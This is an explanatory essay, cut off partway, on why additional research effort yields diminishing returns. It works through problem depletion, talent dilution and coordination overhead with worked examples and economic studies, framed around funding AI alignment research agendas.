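# Why extra research effort yields less: used-up problems, weaker entrants and coordination costs

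## What are diminishing returns to research, and what can cause them?

Diminishing returns to research occur when each additional unit of research effort yields fewer new results than the one before. Computer chips are a well-known example. For decades, the density of components on a chip doubled on a regular schedule, a pattern known as Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that each doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also present evidence from various industries, products and firms that research effort is rising while research productivity falls.

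We can't tell the cause from the number 18 alone, because it only compares output with people. Early engineers may have used up the easy improvements, later engineers may have been less able, or larger teams may have lost more of the working day to meetings and reviews. Any of these would produce the same ratio, and more than one can occur in the same field.

### Average and marginal return

An *agenda* is a line of research with a shared aim and methods. AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend for them. Its funders divide their money among several agendas, such as interpretability (working out from a model's internals how it computes its answers) and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check).

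A funder choosing between agendas can look at each one's average and marginal returns. The *average return* is the agenda's results so far divided by the effort spent on it. The *marginal return* is the extra results from one more unit of effort, such as a researcher-year (one person working for a year). An imaginary agenda has received 50 researcher-years and produced 100 results of about equal worth. The last row of its record is a forecast.

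| Researcher-years | New results | Total results | Average return so far | Return on this block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 40 | 40 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 11–20 | 25 | 65 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 21–30 | 17 | 82 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 31–40 | 11 | 93 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 41–50 | 7 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 51–60 (forecast) | 4 | 104 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

Suppose an older research agenda has averaged 2.0 results per researcher-year over 50 researcher-years, but will produce only 0.4 per researcher-year over the next ten. A younger agenda has produced 15 results in ten researcher-years and will produce 12 more in the next ten, so its average return is 1.5 and its marginal return is 1.2. A funder who ranks the two by average return will give the next ten researcher-years of funding to the older agenda and get 4 results instead of 12. The funder won't soon discover the mistake by comparing averages, because the older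 agenda's average will still be 1.7 after the grant, above the 1.35 that the younger one would have reached with the same money.

The funder has only the first five rows when deciding. They know the average return but have to guess the marginal return, because nobody has those results yet. That guess depends on why the numbers in the last column have been falling.

### Three causes

*Problem depletion* means that returns fall because researchers have already solved the easier or more valuable problems. Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, gives an extreme case from anatomy, where no major internal organs have been left to find since Ivar Sandström discovered the human parathyroid gland in 1880. More often, the easier problems run out gradually. The first asteroid that astronomers found, Ceres, was so large that they took it for a planet. By Arbesman's fit, the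 average diameter of newly found asteroids then shrank by about 2.5% a year over two centuries, halving roughly every 28 years. Astronomers still found asteroids at a growing rate over most of that time. Arbesman treats the pace of discovery as the product of effort and ease, so rising effort can hide depletion for a long time.

*Talent dilution* means that returns fall because people who join later are on average less able at the work than those already there. In Denmark, for example, the government required universities to take on more PhD students from 2002, and the yearly intake rose from about 1,200 to about 2,400 by 2012. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2024), in *Tapping into Talent*, matched entrants to their scores on the Danish military's test for conscripts. The entrants' average IQ percentile had shown no clear trend before the expansion, but fell by about 0.6 points a year during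 it. The larger cohorts produced more innovation in total but less per person. The test covers only men, and IQ is a rough measure of research ability, but the decline is what one would expect if universities admit the strongest applicants first.

*Coordination overhead* is the time a group spends communicating, planning, reviewing and supervising, and it grows with the size of the group. The standard example is a proverb among programmers from Fred Brooks, who managed IBM's OS/360 operating-system project. He wrote in 1975 that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". The entry *Brooks's Law* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, explains that the gain from splitting work among N programmers grows in proportion to N, while the effort of coordinating and merging their work grows in proportion to N squared. A team of five contains 10 pairs of people who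 may need to talk to each other, a team of ten contains 45, and a team of twenty contains 190.

Large groups also suffer from *duplication*, in which two people or teams do the same work, sometimes without knowing it, and society pays for it twice. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, give the example of two researchers who independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing. They also describe patent races, in which rivals knowingly pursue the same chip design.

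### The idea production function

Economists put these forces into one formula, the *idea production function*, which gives the flow of new results from the stock of past results and the amount and quality of research labour. Ekerdt and Wu (2026), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, write it as

dA/dt = χ · A^φ · Z^λ

- **A** is the stock of results, meaning everything researchers have found so far.
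- **dA/dt** is the rate at which that stock grows: new results per year.
- **Z** is research labour, the number of researchers times their average ability. Ten researchers of ability 1 and twenty of ability 0.5 both give a Z of 10.
- **φ** (phi) sets how the stock of past results affects the finding of new ones.
- **λ** (lambda) sets how much output rises when more research labour is at work at the same moment.
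- **χ** (chi) is a constant that scales the whole. In practice it ends up holding whatever the other symbols leave out.

Besides researchers, research needs *complementary inputs* such as compute, supervisors or access to models, and the formula has no separate term for them. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that someone measuring software progress by counting researchers may overlook the growing computing power behind the researchers' experiments. An agenda that is short of compute can show falling output per researcher even without used-up problems, weaker entrants or coordination costs.

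Depletion lowers the exponent φ. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. Old results also help researchers find new ones, an effect Jones calls "standing on shoulders", and this raises φ. Because φ measures only the net effect, it can be positive even when there is a good deal of depletion.

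Suppose researchers start out finding 10 results a year, and the stock of results then grows from 100 to 400 while research labour stays the same. If φ is 0.5, they now find 20 a year. If φ is 0, they still find 10, and if φ is −0.5, they find 5. A funder who counts results would speak of diminishing returns only in the last case. Growth economists mostly care about proportional growth, which falls even in the first case, from 10% a year (10 new results on a stock of 100) to 5% (20 on 400). They therefore speak of diminishing returns whenever φ is below 1. (Erdil and colleagues write the formula for the proportional rate directly, with an exponent β that equals 1 − φ.) The chip example shows diminishing returns in the growth economists' sense, since a doubling is a proportional gain. The same agenda can have diminishing returns by one measure and not by the other, so it helps to check which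 one an author is using before borrowing an estimate of φ.

Dilution is a fall in Z, the average ability of the researchers. In the 2024 draft of their paper, Ekerdt and Wu state that average ability falls when the marginal researcher, the one drawn in by the expansion, is less able than the average researcher already there. Growth alone does not cause dilution. If an agenda becomes fashionable and attracts stronger people than its founders, its average ability rises.

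The exponent λ represents both duplication and coordination overhead. Doubling the number of equally able researchers doubles the flow of results if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, so output per head falls by 29%. Jones argues that λ is below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, which Jones and Williams call the "stepping on toes" effect. Coordination overhead fits in the same exponent because it too depends on how many people are working at once. But the formula overstates the output of badly overgrown teams. It implies that an extra researcher always adds something as long as λ is above zero, whereas an extra programmer on Brooks's late software project makes it later.

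The formula also gives the marginal return at a single moment. Differentiating it with respect to Z shows that one more unit of research labour adds λ times the present output per unit of research labour. Suppose λ is 0.75 and the next person hired is 0.8 times as able as the present average. That person will add 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 times what the average researcher on the agenda now produces. Even an up-to-date figure for output per head therefore overstates what the next hire will add, before accounting for any depletion.

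### What each cause depends on

If a funder doubles an agenda's staff from ten researchers to twenty and output rises from 20 results a year to about 28, output per researcher falls from 2.0 to 1.4. Used-up problems, weaker entrants and coordination costs could each explain this fall on their own, but they imply different answers about how much half of the current staff would produce alone.

| Cause | What would make twenty researchers produce 28 | The ten original staff alone | The ten newcomers alone |
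| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem depletion | The stock of results has doubled, with φ = −0.5 | 14 | 14 |
| Talent dilution | Each newcomer is 0.4 times as able as the originals | 20 | 8 |
| Coordination overhead | λ = 0.5 | 20 | 20 |

(Each row assumes that the other two causes are absent, so that φ is 0, λ is 1 or everyone is equally able, as the case requires.)

Depletion depends on *cumulative effort*, all the researcher-years an agenda has received since it began, because that effort produced the existing stock of results. Cutting staff does not reverse depletion. The ten researchers who remain produce 14 results a year between them, and that number keeps falling as they work. An agenda with a tiny staff today can be heavily depleted if a large staff worked on it for a decade.

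Measuring cumulative research effort requires a judgement about whose work to count. For computer chess, Erdil and colleagues point out that one could count only the people working on the leading chess programs, or every researcher in the world who works on game-playing programs. They note that in a new field the narrow count can grow far faster because it starts from a lower base. The same choice arises for a young research agenda that borrows most of its methods from an older, related one.

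Dilution depends on the ability of the next entrant, so the size of a research agenda matters only through how far down the pool of candidates recruitment has gone. Ekerdt and Wu point out that if an economy's population grows and researchers remain a constant share of it, the number of researchers rises but their average ability does not fall, because new researchers come from the same part of the ability distribution as existing ones. They therefore call dilution a transitional source of diminishing returns, which ends when the share stops rising. A λ below 1 keeps lowering returns after that, because its effect depends on the number of researchers, which continues to grow.

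Coordination overhead depends on *current headcount*. In the table, either half of the staff working alone gets back to 20 results a year, however long the larger group existed. Duplication also depends on current headcount, though researchers on a long-running agenda may have better habits for avoiding it.

### Why a funder needs to know the cause

Suppose the funder responds to the drop by moving all twenty people to a new agenda, as promising as the old one was before the expansion. If depletion caused the drop, they will produce 40 results a year. If dilution caused it, they will still produce 28, because they bring their abilities with them. If coordination overhead caused it, they will also still produce 28, provided they move as a single group of twenty.

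Dilution is a reason to improve recruitment, and the Danish figures suggest that there is room to do so. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 90% of men in the top 1% for IQ did not enrol in a PhD, even when their fathers were in the richest 5%. Talented people may still be available when an expansion fails to attract them, and funders can spend money on making research affordable or appealing to them instead of on more places for the next-best applicants.

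Smaller teams reduce coordination overhead. If that overhead were the whole problem, splitting the team of twenty into two independent groups of ten on the same agenda would raise output from 28 to 40. But λ also covers duplication, and two groups that don't talk to each other are more likely to do the same work twice. A funder who knows only that λ is low therefore cannot tell whether to split a large team or get its members to talk more.

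## Do the easy problems run out?

Depletion lowers the yield of research long before an agenda runs out of problems. Suppose an agenda holds 100 results that could be found, and a researcher has about a 2% chance of finding any given one in a year of work. At the start, a year of work yields about two results (0.02 × 100). Once researchers have found half of the results, a year of work yields about one, even though the researcher is as able and works as hard as before.

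After E researcher-years, the expected number of results found is 100 × (1 − e^(−0.02E)). The middle column of the table applies this formula to successive blocks of ten researcher-years.

| Researcher-years | New results if all are equally easy | New results if half are easy and half hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 18 | 17 |
| 11–20 | 15 | 13 |
| 21–30 | 12 | 10 |
| 31–40 | 10 | 7 |
| 41–50 | 8 | 6 |
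| 51–60 | 7 | 4 |

In the right-hand column, 50 of the results are easy, with a rate of 0.035, and the other 50 are hard, with a rate of 0.005, so the average is still 0.02. Returns now fall faster. After 50 researcher-years, the researchers have found about 41 of the easy results and 11 of the hard ones, so most of what remains is hard. This happens even if nobody picks the easy problems on purpose.

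In this model, the number of results found depends only on total effort. Ten researchers reach the last row of the table in six years and sixty reach it in one, and both groups find 70 results if all are equally easy. A funder who keeps headcount at ten will still see yearly output fall from 18 results to 7 over the six years. If the funder halves the staff for the sixth year, the remaining five find 3.5 results, or 0.70 each instead of 0.67.

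### When each result has to beat the last

The pool model suits fields where each result counts separately, such as the discovery of organs or asteroids. In other fields, a new result is useful only if it is better than the best one so far. A new corn variety that yields less than the one farmers already grow is of no use to them. In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum published a model of this kind of search, in which researchers draw ideas at random and an idea raises productivity only if it beats every earlier one.

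If all ideas come from the same distribution, the hundredth idea is as likely to be the best of the hundred as any other, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of setting a new record. In general, the nth idea has a 1/n chance. A team that draws ten ideas a year can expect about 2.9 records in its first year, 0.7 in its second and 0.1 in its tenth. Records become rarer because each one raises the standard that the next has to beat, even though the supply of ideas is unlimited and later ideas are as good on average as earlier ones.

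Going from 10 ideas to 100 brings about 2.3 new records (ideas better than all earlier ones), and going from 100 to 1,000 brings about 2.3 more. To keep records coming at a steady pace, the total number of ideas drawn has to grow by a constant percentage each year, and eventually the number of researchers does too. How much each record improves on the last depends on how the quality of ideas is distributed. If it follows a Pareto distribution (one with a long tail of rare, very good ideas) with an exponent of 3, each record is on average 1.5 times as good as the one before, no matter how good that one was. If there is a ceiling, such as a physical limit on crop yields, the improvements get smaller as well as rarer.

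### When nobody knows how hard the problems are

A funder usually doesn't know how many results an agenda holds or how hard they are to find. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimates the chance of solving a single problem when we can't guess its difficulty even to within a factor of ten. The essay assumes that a problem is solved once total effort reaches a threshold, D, and that any less effort achieves nothing. Cotton-Barratt proposes spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that D is as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 10,000. If x is the smallest plausible difficulty and y the largest, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

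Suppose D lies somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. Then the chance of success is 25% by 100 researcher-years and 50% by 1,000, and each doubling of total effort adds about 7.5 percentage points. A doubling costs 100 researcher-years in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Judged from the outset, one more researcher-year therefore adds about 0.11 percentage points to the chance of success after 100 researcher-years and about 0.011 after 1,000. (If the first 1,000 have already failed, the next one has about a 0.022% chance, because the failure rules out the lower values of D and makes each remaining value likelier.)

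With a single problem, the return falls because a long run of failure is evidence that the problem is hard, not because problems are being used up. Cotton-Barratt gets the same pattern for a whole field, where it does come from using up the easier problems. Suppose a field has 20 problems that take about one researcher-year each, 20 that take about ten and 20 that take about 100. Researchers who start with the easiest spend 20 researcher-years on the first group, 200 on the second and 2,000 on the third. If hard problems are worth the same on average as easy ones, each group yields the same benefit for ten times the effort of the one before. Returns are then *logarithmic*, meaning that every doubling of total effort adds about the same benefit.

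The logarithmic rule holds roughly even when researchers don't take the problems in the ideal order. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, in which researchers know nothing about difficulty and divide their effort equally among the unsolved problems. They solve 16 problems with 200 units of effort, 58 with 1,000 and 81 with 2,000. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the marginal return falls by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule.

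The logarithmic rule and the pool model lead to different advice about agendas that have already received a lot of work. The following table compares them, assuming in both cases that going from 10 researcher-years to 20 yields 15 results.

| Total effort grows from | New results, pool model | New results, logarithmic rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 to 40 | 22 | 15 |
| 40 to 80 | 25 | 15 |
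| 80 to 160 | 16 | 15 |
| 160 to 320 | 4 | 15 |

A funder with data on the agenda only up to 160 researcher-years could easily fail to tell which model is right, and the choice makes almost a fourfold difference to the next grant. The logarithmic rule is a default for when one lacks knowledge of the particular field, and specific knowledge should override it. In early 2020, for example, nobody had spent anything on a COVID-19 vaccine, but going from $1 million to $2 million would not have noticeably raised the chance of vaccinating billions of people, because distribution alone costs far more. Cotton-Barratt warns that the rule can fail near the beginning and the end of a field.

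### Chips, crops and medicine

Bloom and colleagues looked for depletion in American data. They divided the growth rate of each outcome they studied, such as crop yields, by the number of researchers working on it, and called the ratio research productivity. Many models of economic growth imply that this ratio is constant, which would let a fixed number of researchers keep an economy growing at a fixed rate forever.

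The number of "effective researchers" is research spending divided by the average income of men with a college degree, not a headcount. A company that spends $10 million when that income is $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, even if it has hired only 60 people and spent the rest on equipment. This measure has the advantage of including equipment, and it counts a less able researcher as less than one person if they earn less. Erdil and colleagues note that the adjustment for ability may be incomplete, because the marginal researcher may be less productive than the average one in ways that wages don't reflect. Some of the measured decline in research productivity may therefore be talent dilution.

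For Moore's law, Bloom and colleagues got their 18-fold figure by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from 1971 to 2014, while chip density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year. The figure depends on which spending they count. It is 8 if they count only the share of each firm's research that its patents suggest was about semiconductors, and 26 under a broader definition. Counting Intel alone gives 347, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

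"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in crops by American yields per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Effective research on improving corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, and research productivity fell by a factor of 52. With research on protecting crops from pests and weeds included, research productivity fell by a factor of only 12 for corn and rose slightly for cotton.

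Bloom and colleagues found that research effort in the pharmaceutical industry rose ninefold from 1970 to 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend until a rise at the end. Approvals per effective researcher had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then recovered to a fifth of their 1970 level by 2014. For cancer and heart disease, they compared the years of life saved by lower mortality with the number of publications on the disease, their measure of research effort. Each publication of a clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. When they counted all publications, however, research productivity for cancer fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006, compared with 4.8 for clinical trials. Productivity also rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, so returns may increase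 in the early years of a field.

Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5% a year, which halves it every 13 years. Most of this fall comes from the rise in effort, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

These cases are not a random sample, because Bloom and colleagues could use only fields where they could match an outcome with the research behind it. Erdil and colleagues report that Bloom's team had wanted to include the falling price of light but couldn't count everyone whose work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had contributed to it.

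### What a fall in proportional growth means

Apart from the medical cases, Bloom and colleagues measure proportional growth, so research productivity in their sense can fall even if each researcher finds as many results as ever. They define an idea as a proportional improvement, and say that a more accurate title for their paper might refer to exponential growth getting harder to achieve.

Whether chip researchers became less productive depends on whether progress is measured as percentage growth or as components added. Density that doubles every two years from 1971 to 2014 rises about three-million-fold. Raising it by a given percentage took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, but each effective researcher was adding well over 100,000 times as many components per chip.

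For each of their cases of proportional growth, Bloom and colleagues report β (that is, 1 − φ).

| Case | Yearly change in research productivity | β | φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corn, seed research only | −9.9% | 7.2 | −6.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | −6.2% | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | +1.3% | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| Whole economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | −2.4 |

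A researcher's absolute output falls only when φ is below 0. For chips, φ is well above 0, even though they are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. Corn's φ is well below 0, so each researcher added fewer bushels as well as a smaller percentage. New drugs also became scarcer in absolute terms, since they are measured by the number of approvals.

Even a negative φ in this table does not measure depletion alone, because Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which puts any losses from duplication or coordination into φ. They argue that a lower λ would change the size of the decline but not its direction. They also mention that established firms may have shifted towards research that defends their market position, which would lower measured research productivity even if good problems were still plentiful.

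### Estimates of φ

Other economists have estimated φ statistically, usually with patents as the measure of results. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018), a meta-analysis of these studies, found an average slightly below 1. An earlier version, *The Production of Knowledge* (2017), gives a confidence interval that extends above 1. Individual estimates vary widely, from 0.02 to 1.44 among the published ones listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022).

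An average near 1 is far above the −2.4 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for the whole economy. Doubling the stock of results raises the output of the same researchers by 87% if φ is 0.9 and cuts it by 81% if φ is −2.4. Part of the gap comes from what each study counts as a result. Neves and Sequeira found lower estimates in studies that didn't measure existing knowledge by the stock of patents, and a country can produce many more patents without its productivity growing any faster.

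Neither figure is much help to a funder assessing a particular agenda. The estimates of φ that Besiroglu and colleagues list come from national data, which mix exhausted lines of research with new ones. A constant φ also doesn't fit a single pool of results. In the model with 100 equally easy results, the φ that describes the next small change in output is −0.25 after researchers have found 20 of them, −1 after 50 and −4 after 80. Someone who estimated φ from the early years of such an agenda would greatly underestimate the later decline.

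### Topics that rise and decline

A research topic is closer in size to an agenda than a whole economy is. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of individual topics through the abstracts of over 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020. An algorithm grouped words that tend to appear together into 90 topics and described each article as a mixture of them. Robert Lucas's 1988 article on economic development, for example, is 37% "economic growth" and 3% "dynamic stochastic models", with the rest spread thinly over other topics. A topic's importance in a given year is the share of that year's articles that have it among their ten main topics.

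For 62 of the 90 topics, this share rose to a single peak and then declined. Another five declined throughout and eight grew throughout, possibly because the data cover only the part of the same curve after or before the peak. The remaining 15 don't fit this pattern because they regained importance after a decline. Aghion and colleagues compare the typical curve to picking fruit, where researchers take what hangs low and the rest is harder to reach.

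But the number of articles on a typical topic kept rising after its share had peaked. A share can fall because other topics grow faster. If a topic goes from 200 of 2,000 articles to 300 of 6,000, its share halves while its output rises by half. Economists may also leave a topic that still has plenty of good problems because a newer one is more fashionable or has better data. A falling share shows that researchers' attention has moved, which could happen whether or not the problems had run out.

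Rising article counts don't rule out depletion either. A topic's returns are its results divided by the effort that went into it, and Aghion and colleagues have no measure of effort by topic. They report that, across the whole sample, articles grew by 3.2% a year and authors by 4.7%. Over 70 years, articles therefore increased about ninefold and authors about 25-fold, so articles per author fell by almost two thirds. They attribute this fall to their fixed list of journals. Researchers in the sample increasingly publish elsewhere, and their total output per head, adjusted for co-authorship, has risen.

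More articles could also mean more trivial articles, so Aghion and colleagues looked at quality. Citations per topic grew over time, though they concede that this may only reflect the growing number of citing articles. They also measured how widely an article's references range over other topics, how widely later articles use it, and how far its text departs from the work it cites. None of these measures fell after a topic's peak. This is evidence against the idea that economists in ageing topics have only minor contributions left to make, but it assumes that references and wording are a good guide to what an article contributes.

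A study of entrepreneurship and business research reached the opposite conclusion. Wim Naudé, an economist at RWTH Aachen University, estimates that the average "disruption score" of the field's papers, which is meant to capture how far a paper displaces earlier work, fell by a factor of 36 between the 1960s and the 2010s. Using an idea production function, he concludes that the field is running out of easy problems and that its researchers are also duplicating one another's work. We can't tell from these two studies whether entrepreneurship research is more depleted than economics or whether the disruption score is a harsher measure.

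### Evidence from firms

If depletion caused the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured, firms should get less and less from their research. Klüppel and Knott (2023) tested this in *Are ideas being fished out?* by estimating how the new knowledge that American firms produce depends on the stock of existing knowledge. They found that new knowledge rises with the stock, and that the highest research productivity any firm achieves has also risen over time. Research productivity still declined from year to year after they accounted for knowledge and research labour, so they accept the decline but doubt that depletion explains it. Their result concerns the net effect of past knowledge, so some lines of research could still be running out of ideas if old results help enough in others.

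Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 to estimate how much a firm's output rises with its stock of past research. They found that the marginal return on that stock had doubled since the 1970s. They also ask why, if research productivity in firms really fell by 8–10% a year, firms kept increasing their research budgets, when one would expect them to cut back on something that returns less each year.

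One explanation for slow productivity growth is that innovations go out of date faster. When rivals do more research, they replace a firm's product with a better one sooner. For example, VisiCalc, the personal-computer spreadsheet introduced in 1979, faced more than 18 rivals before Lotus's program displaced it in 1983. A firm has to keep replacing obsolete knowledge, so its stock of knowledge grows slowly even though its research works well. The estimates don't settle whether society is running out of problems to solve, because they measure the firm's own return on research. A firm can raise that return by taking customers from a rival, which adds less to total productivity than to the firm's revenue.

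Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, avoid this problem by separating the link between research and ideas from the link between ideas and growth. They matched American firms to their patents from 1977 to 2021. Falling patents per researcher had helped motivate early models of depletion, including Kortum's. Fort and colleagues found the same fall among publicly listed firms, but across all firms, patents per dollar of research spending rose from 1977 to 2017. Citations by outsiders and counts of breakthrough patents, two measures of quality, also rose.

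They also estimated how a firm's patenting changes when it spends more on research. In the late 1970s, a 10% increase in spending was associated with about 2.6% more patents. By 2016, it was associated with about 4.8% more. Since 4.8% is still less than 10%, an extra dollar yields fewer patents than the average dollar, but the gap has narrowed. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken either. The growth that patents don't account for did decline, perhaps because firms now benefit less from each other's ideas.

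Fort and colleagues concede that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas may be getting harder to find. Changes in how the patent office grants patents could also affect the counts, though the estimates of what a firm gets for extra spending adjust for changes that affect all firms equally. Together, the firm studies make it hard to believe that research in general is running out of problems. They are weaker evidence about any single line of research, because a firm can leave a depleted line and start another.

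### How a pool refills

A line of research can also recover without anyone leaving it. *Replenishment* happens when a new tool or object of study gives researchers problems they could not have worked on before. In computer chess, for example, programmers had been improving the open-source program Stockfish in mostly small steps since 2013. When they added neural networks in 2020, the program's efficiency (how little computing it needs for a given standard of play) jumped, and Erdil and colleagues had to allow for this when they modelled its progress.

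A new tool may speed up discovery or add new problems to the pool of 100 results. After 60 researcher-years about 30 results are left, and the next ten researcher-years would normally find 5 or 6 of them. If the tool doubles the rate of discovery, those ten researcher-years find 10, but the pool gains no new results and empties twice as fast. If the tool instead adds 50 new problems, they find 14 or 15, and returns stay higher for much longer. A funder who sees output rise after a new tool arrives can't tell at first which of these has happened.

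Old results can also refill the pool by raising new questions. If every two results raise one new findable problem, the original 100 problems eventually lead to 200 in total, and returns fall at half the speed. If each result raises one new problem, returns don't fall at all. Cotton-Barratt suspects that many fields are like this, since more work in a field often seems to increase the number of questions people ask.

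Where new problems instead arrive from outside at a fixed pace, that pace limits what extra staff can achieve. Suppose five arrive each year and ten researchers work on the agenda. The pool settles at 25 open problems, and the team solves five a year. If the funder doubles the team to twenty, output jumps at first, but the pool then shrinks to 12 or 13 open problems and output returns to five a year, so the extra ten people add nothing in the long run. This could happen in an alignment agenda that depends on new AI models for its problems, if such an agenda is depleted at all.

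Aghion and colleagues found a steady supply of new topic combinations in economics. They counted pairs of topics that began to appear together as the two main topics of articles and continued to do so for at least ten years. The number of new pairs per year did not decline over the period, and the pairs tended to join younger topics than chance would predict. They use this to explain how the discipline can keep growing while most of its topics decline.

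Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell 41-fold across the economy as a whole, which is evidence against the idea that new technologies make up for declining productivity in older ones. If research moved from steam engines to electric power to semiconductors as each became less productive, productivity would fall within every technology but hold steady overall. They note one possible exception. The search for new kinds of product might be as productive as ever if the number of people doing it never grew and all the additional researchers went into improving existing products. They think this unlikely because they know of no model in which that number stays the same as the population grows.

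## Are later researchers weaker than earlier ones?

Whether a field's average talent falls as it grows depends on how people come to join it. Economists usually study this with the *Roy model*, which A. D. Roy introduced in 1951. In this model, people differ in how good they would be at each occupation and choose the one that suits them best, mostly based on pay. When research starts to pay better, it draws in people who had only slightly preferred another occupation.

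These switchers can be better or worse than the people already in research. Suppose a field has two researchers, one who produces work worth 100 and another who produces work worth 90, and both would earn 80 elsewhere. Research pay then rises by 10%. Someone who could do research worth 70 but earns 75 elsewhere now joins, because research would pay them 77. The average falls from 95 to 87. But someone who could do research worth 150 and earns 160 elsewhere would also join, because research would pay them 165, and would raise the average to 113. Economists call it *positive selection* into research when the people on the margin of joining or leaving are weaker than the average researcher. In that case, growth in the number of researchers dilutes their average quality.

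The size of the effect depends on how widely ability varies. Suppose the logarithm of research ability follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that someone one standard deviation above the median is about 1.65 times as able as the median person. If an agenda recruits the ablest share p of a pool of candidates, the average ability of its researchers, as a multiple of the median, is

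e^(σ²/2) · Φ(σ − z) / p

where σ is the standard deviation (0.5), z is the cutoff for recruitment in standard deviations above the mean, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. For the top 0.1%, z is 3.09 and Φ(−2.59) is 0.0048, so the average is 1.13 × 0.0048 / 0.001, or about 5.4.

| Share of the pool recruited | Ability of the weakest recruit | Average ability | Total output |
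| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 0.1% | 4.7 | 5.4 | 1 |
| Top 1% | 3.2 | 3.8 | 7 |
| Top 10% | 1.9 | 2.5 | 45 |

(Ability is a multiple of the median. Total output is a multiple of the first row and assumes no depletion or coordination costs.)

When a research agenda expands from the top 0.1% to the top 1% of ability, ten times the people produce about seven times the output, because the newcomers are about two thirds as able as the original group. Average ability falls less in smaller expansions. An agenda that doubles from the top 0.1% to the top 0.2% loses about 9% of its average ability. The loss is larger if ability varies more widely. With a standard deviation of 1, going from the top 0.1% to the top 1% halves average ability, so ten times the people produce only five times the output.

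### When newcomers are as good or better

The table assumes that recruiters can see ability. In practice they rank candidates by a signal such as grades, a work sample or an interview. If the correlation between the signal and the logarithm of ability is 0.5, the top 0.1% of candidates have an average ability of 2.6 and the top 1% have an average of 2.1, so ten times the people produce 8.4 times the output. If the signal is worthless, dilution disappears, but only because the researchers are no better than people picked at random, with an average ability of 1.1 however many are hired.

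Some signals of research ability are good. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* reports that, among applicants to MIT's economics PhD programme, the admissions committee's rankings were a very strong predictor of long-run research success. An established programme with many applicants can come close to the results in the table.

A new field often can't recruit the strongest researchers first, because its first members are the people who happened to hear of it. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income. Test scores in early childhood explained relatively little of this gap, while growing up around inventors made children more likely to become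 inventors themselves. If exposure matters this much, many people who would have been strong early entrants never considered the work.

A field that chose its founders by an imperfect signal of ability can improve as it grows. Suppose the founders are the top 0.1% by a signal that has a correlation of 0.5 with ability, so their average ability is 2.6. The field then becomes well known and learns to recruit by ability itself. If it takes the top 1%, whose average is 3.8, it has ten times as many people and their average ability is nearly 50% higher.

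In *Selection, Structural Transformation, and the Cost Disease of Services*, Shu found that American workers who left manufacturing for professional services earned more than the people already working there, while those who moved into education, health and public services earned less. These results aren't about research, but they show that newcomers to a growing occupation aren't always weaker.

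Newcomers can also look weaker than earlier cohorts when they are not. Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023), in *Publish or Perish*, studied 5.6 million biomedical articles published over three decades and found that abler authors have longer publishing careers. Suppose every cohort starts with ten researchers of ability 1 and ten of ability 0.5, and the weaker ten leave after five years. Newcomers then average 0.75 and veterans average 1, although every cohort started out the same. A funder who compares this year's recruits with the senior staff would wrongly conclude that recruits have become weaker.

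### American researchers since 1960

No consistent measure of American researchers' ability goes back to 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings with a version of the Roy model. They count college graduates in scientific, engineering or related occupations as researchers if their main activity at work is research or development. The National Survey of College Graduates, which records that activity, began only in 1993, so they take the proportion of researchers in each occupation from the survey and apply it to census data going back to 1960. This assumes that the proportions were stable. They changed little between 2003 and 2021, but the survey can't show whether that was also true in the 1960s.

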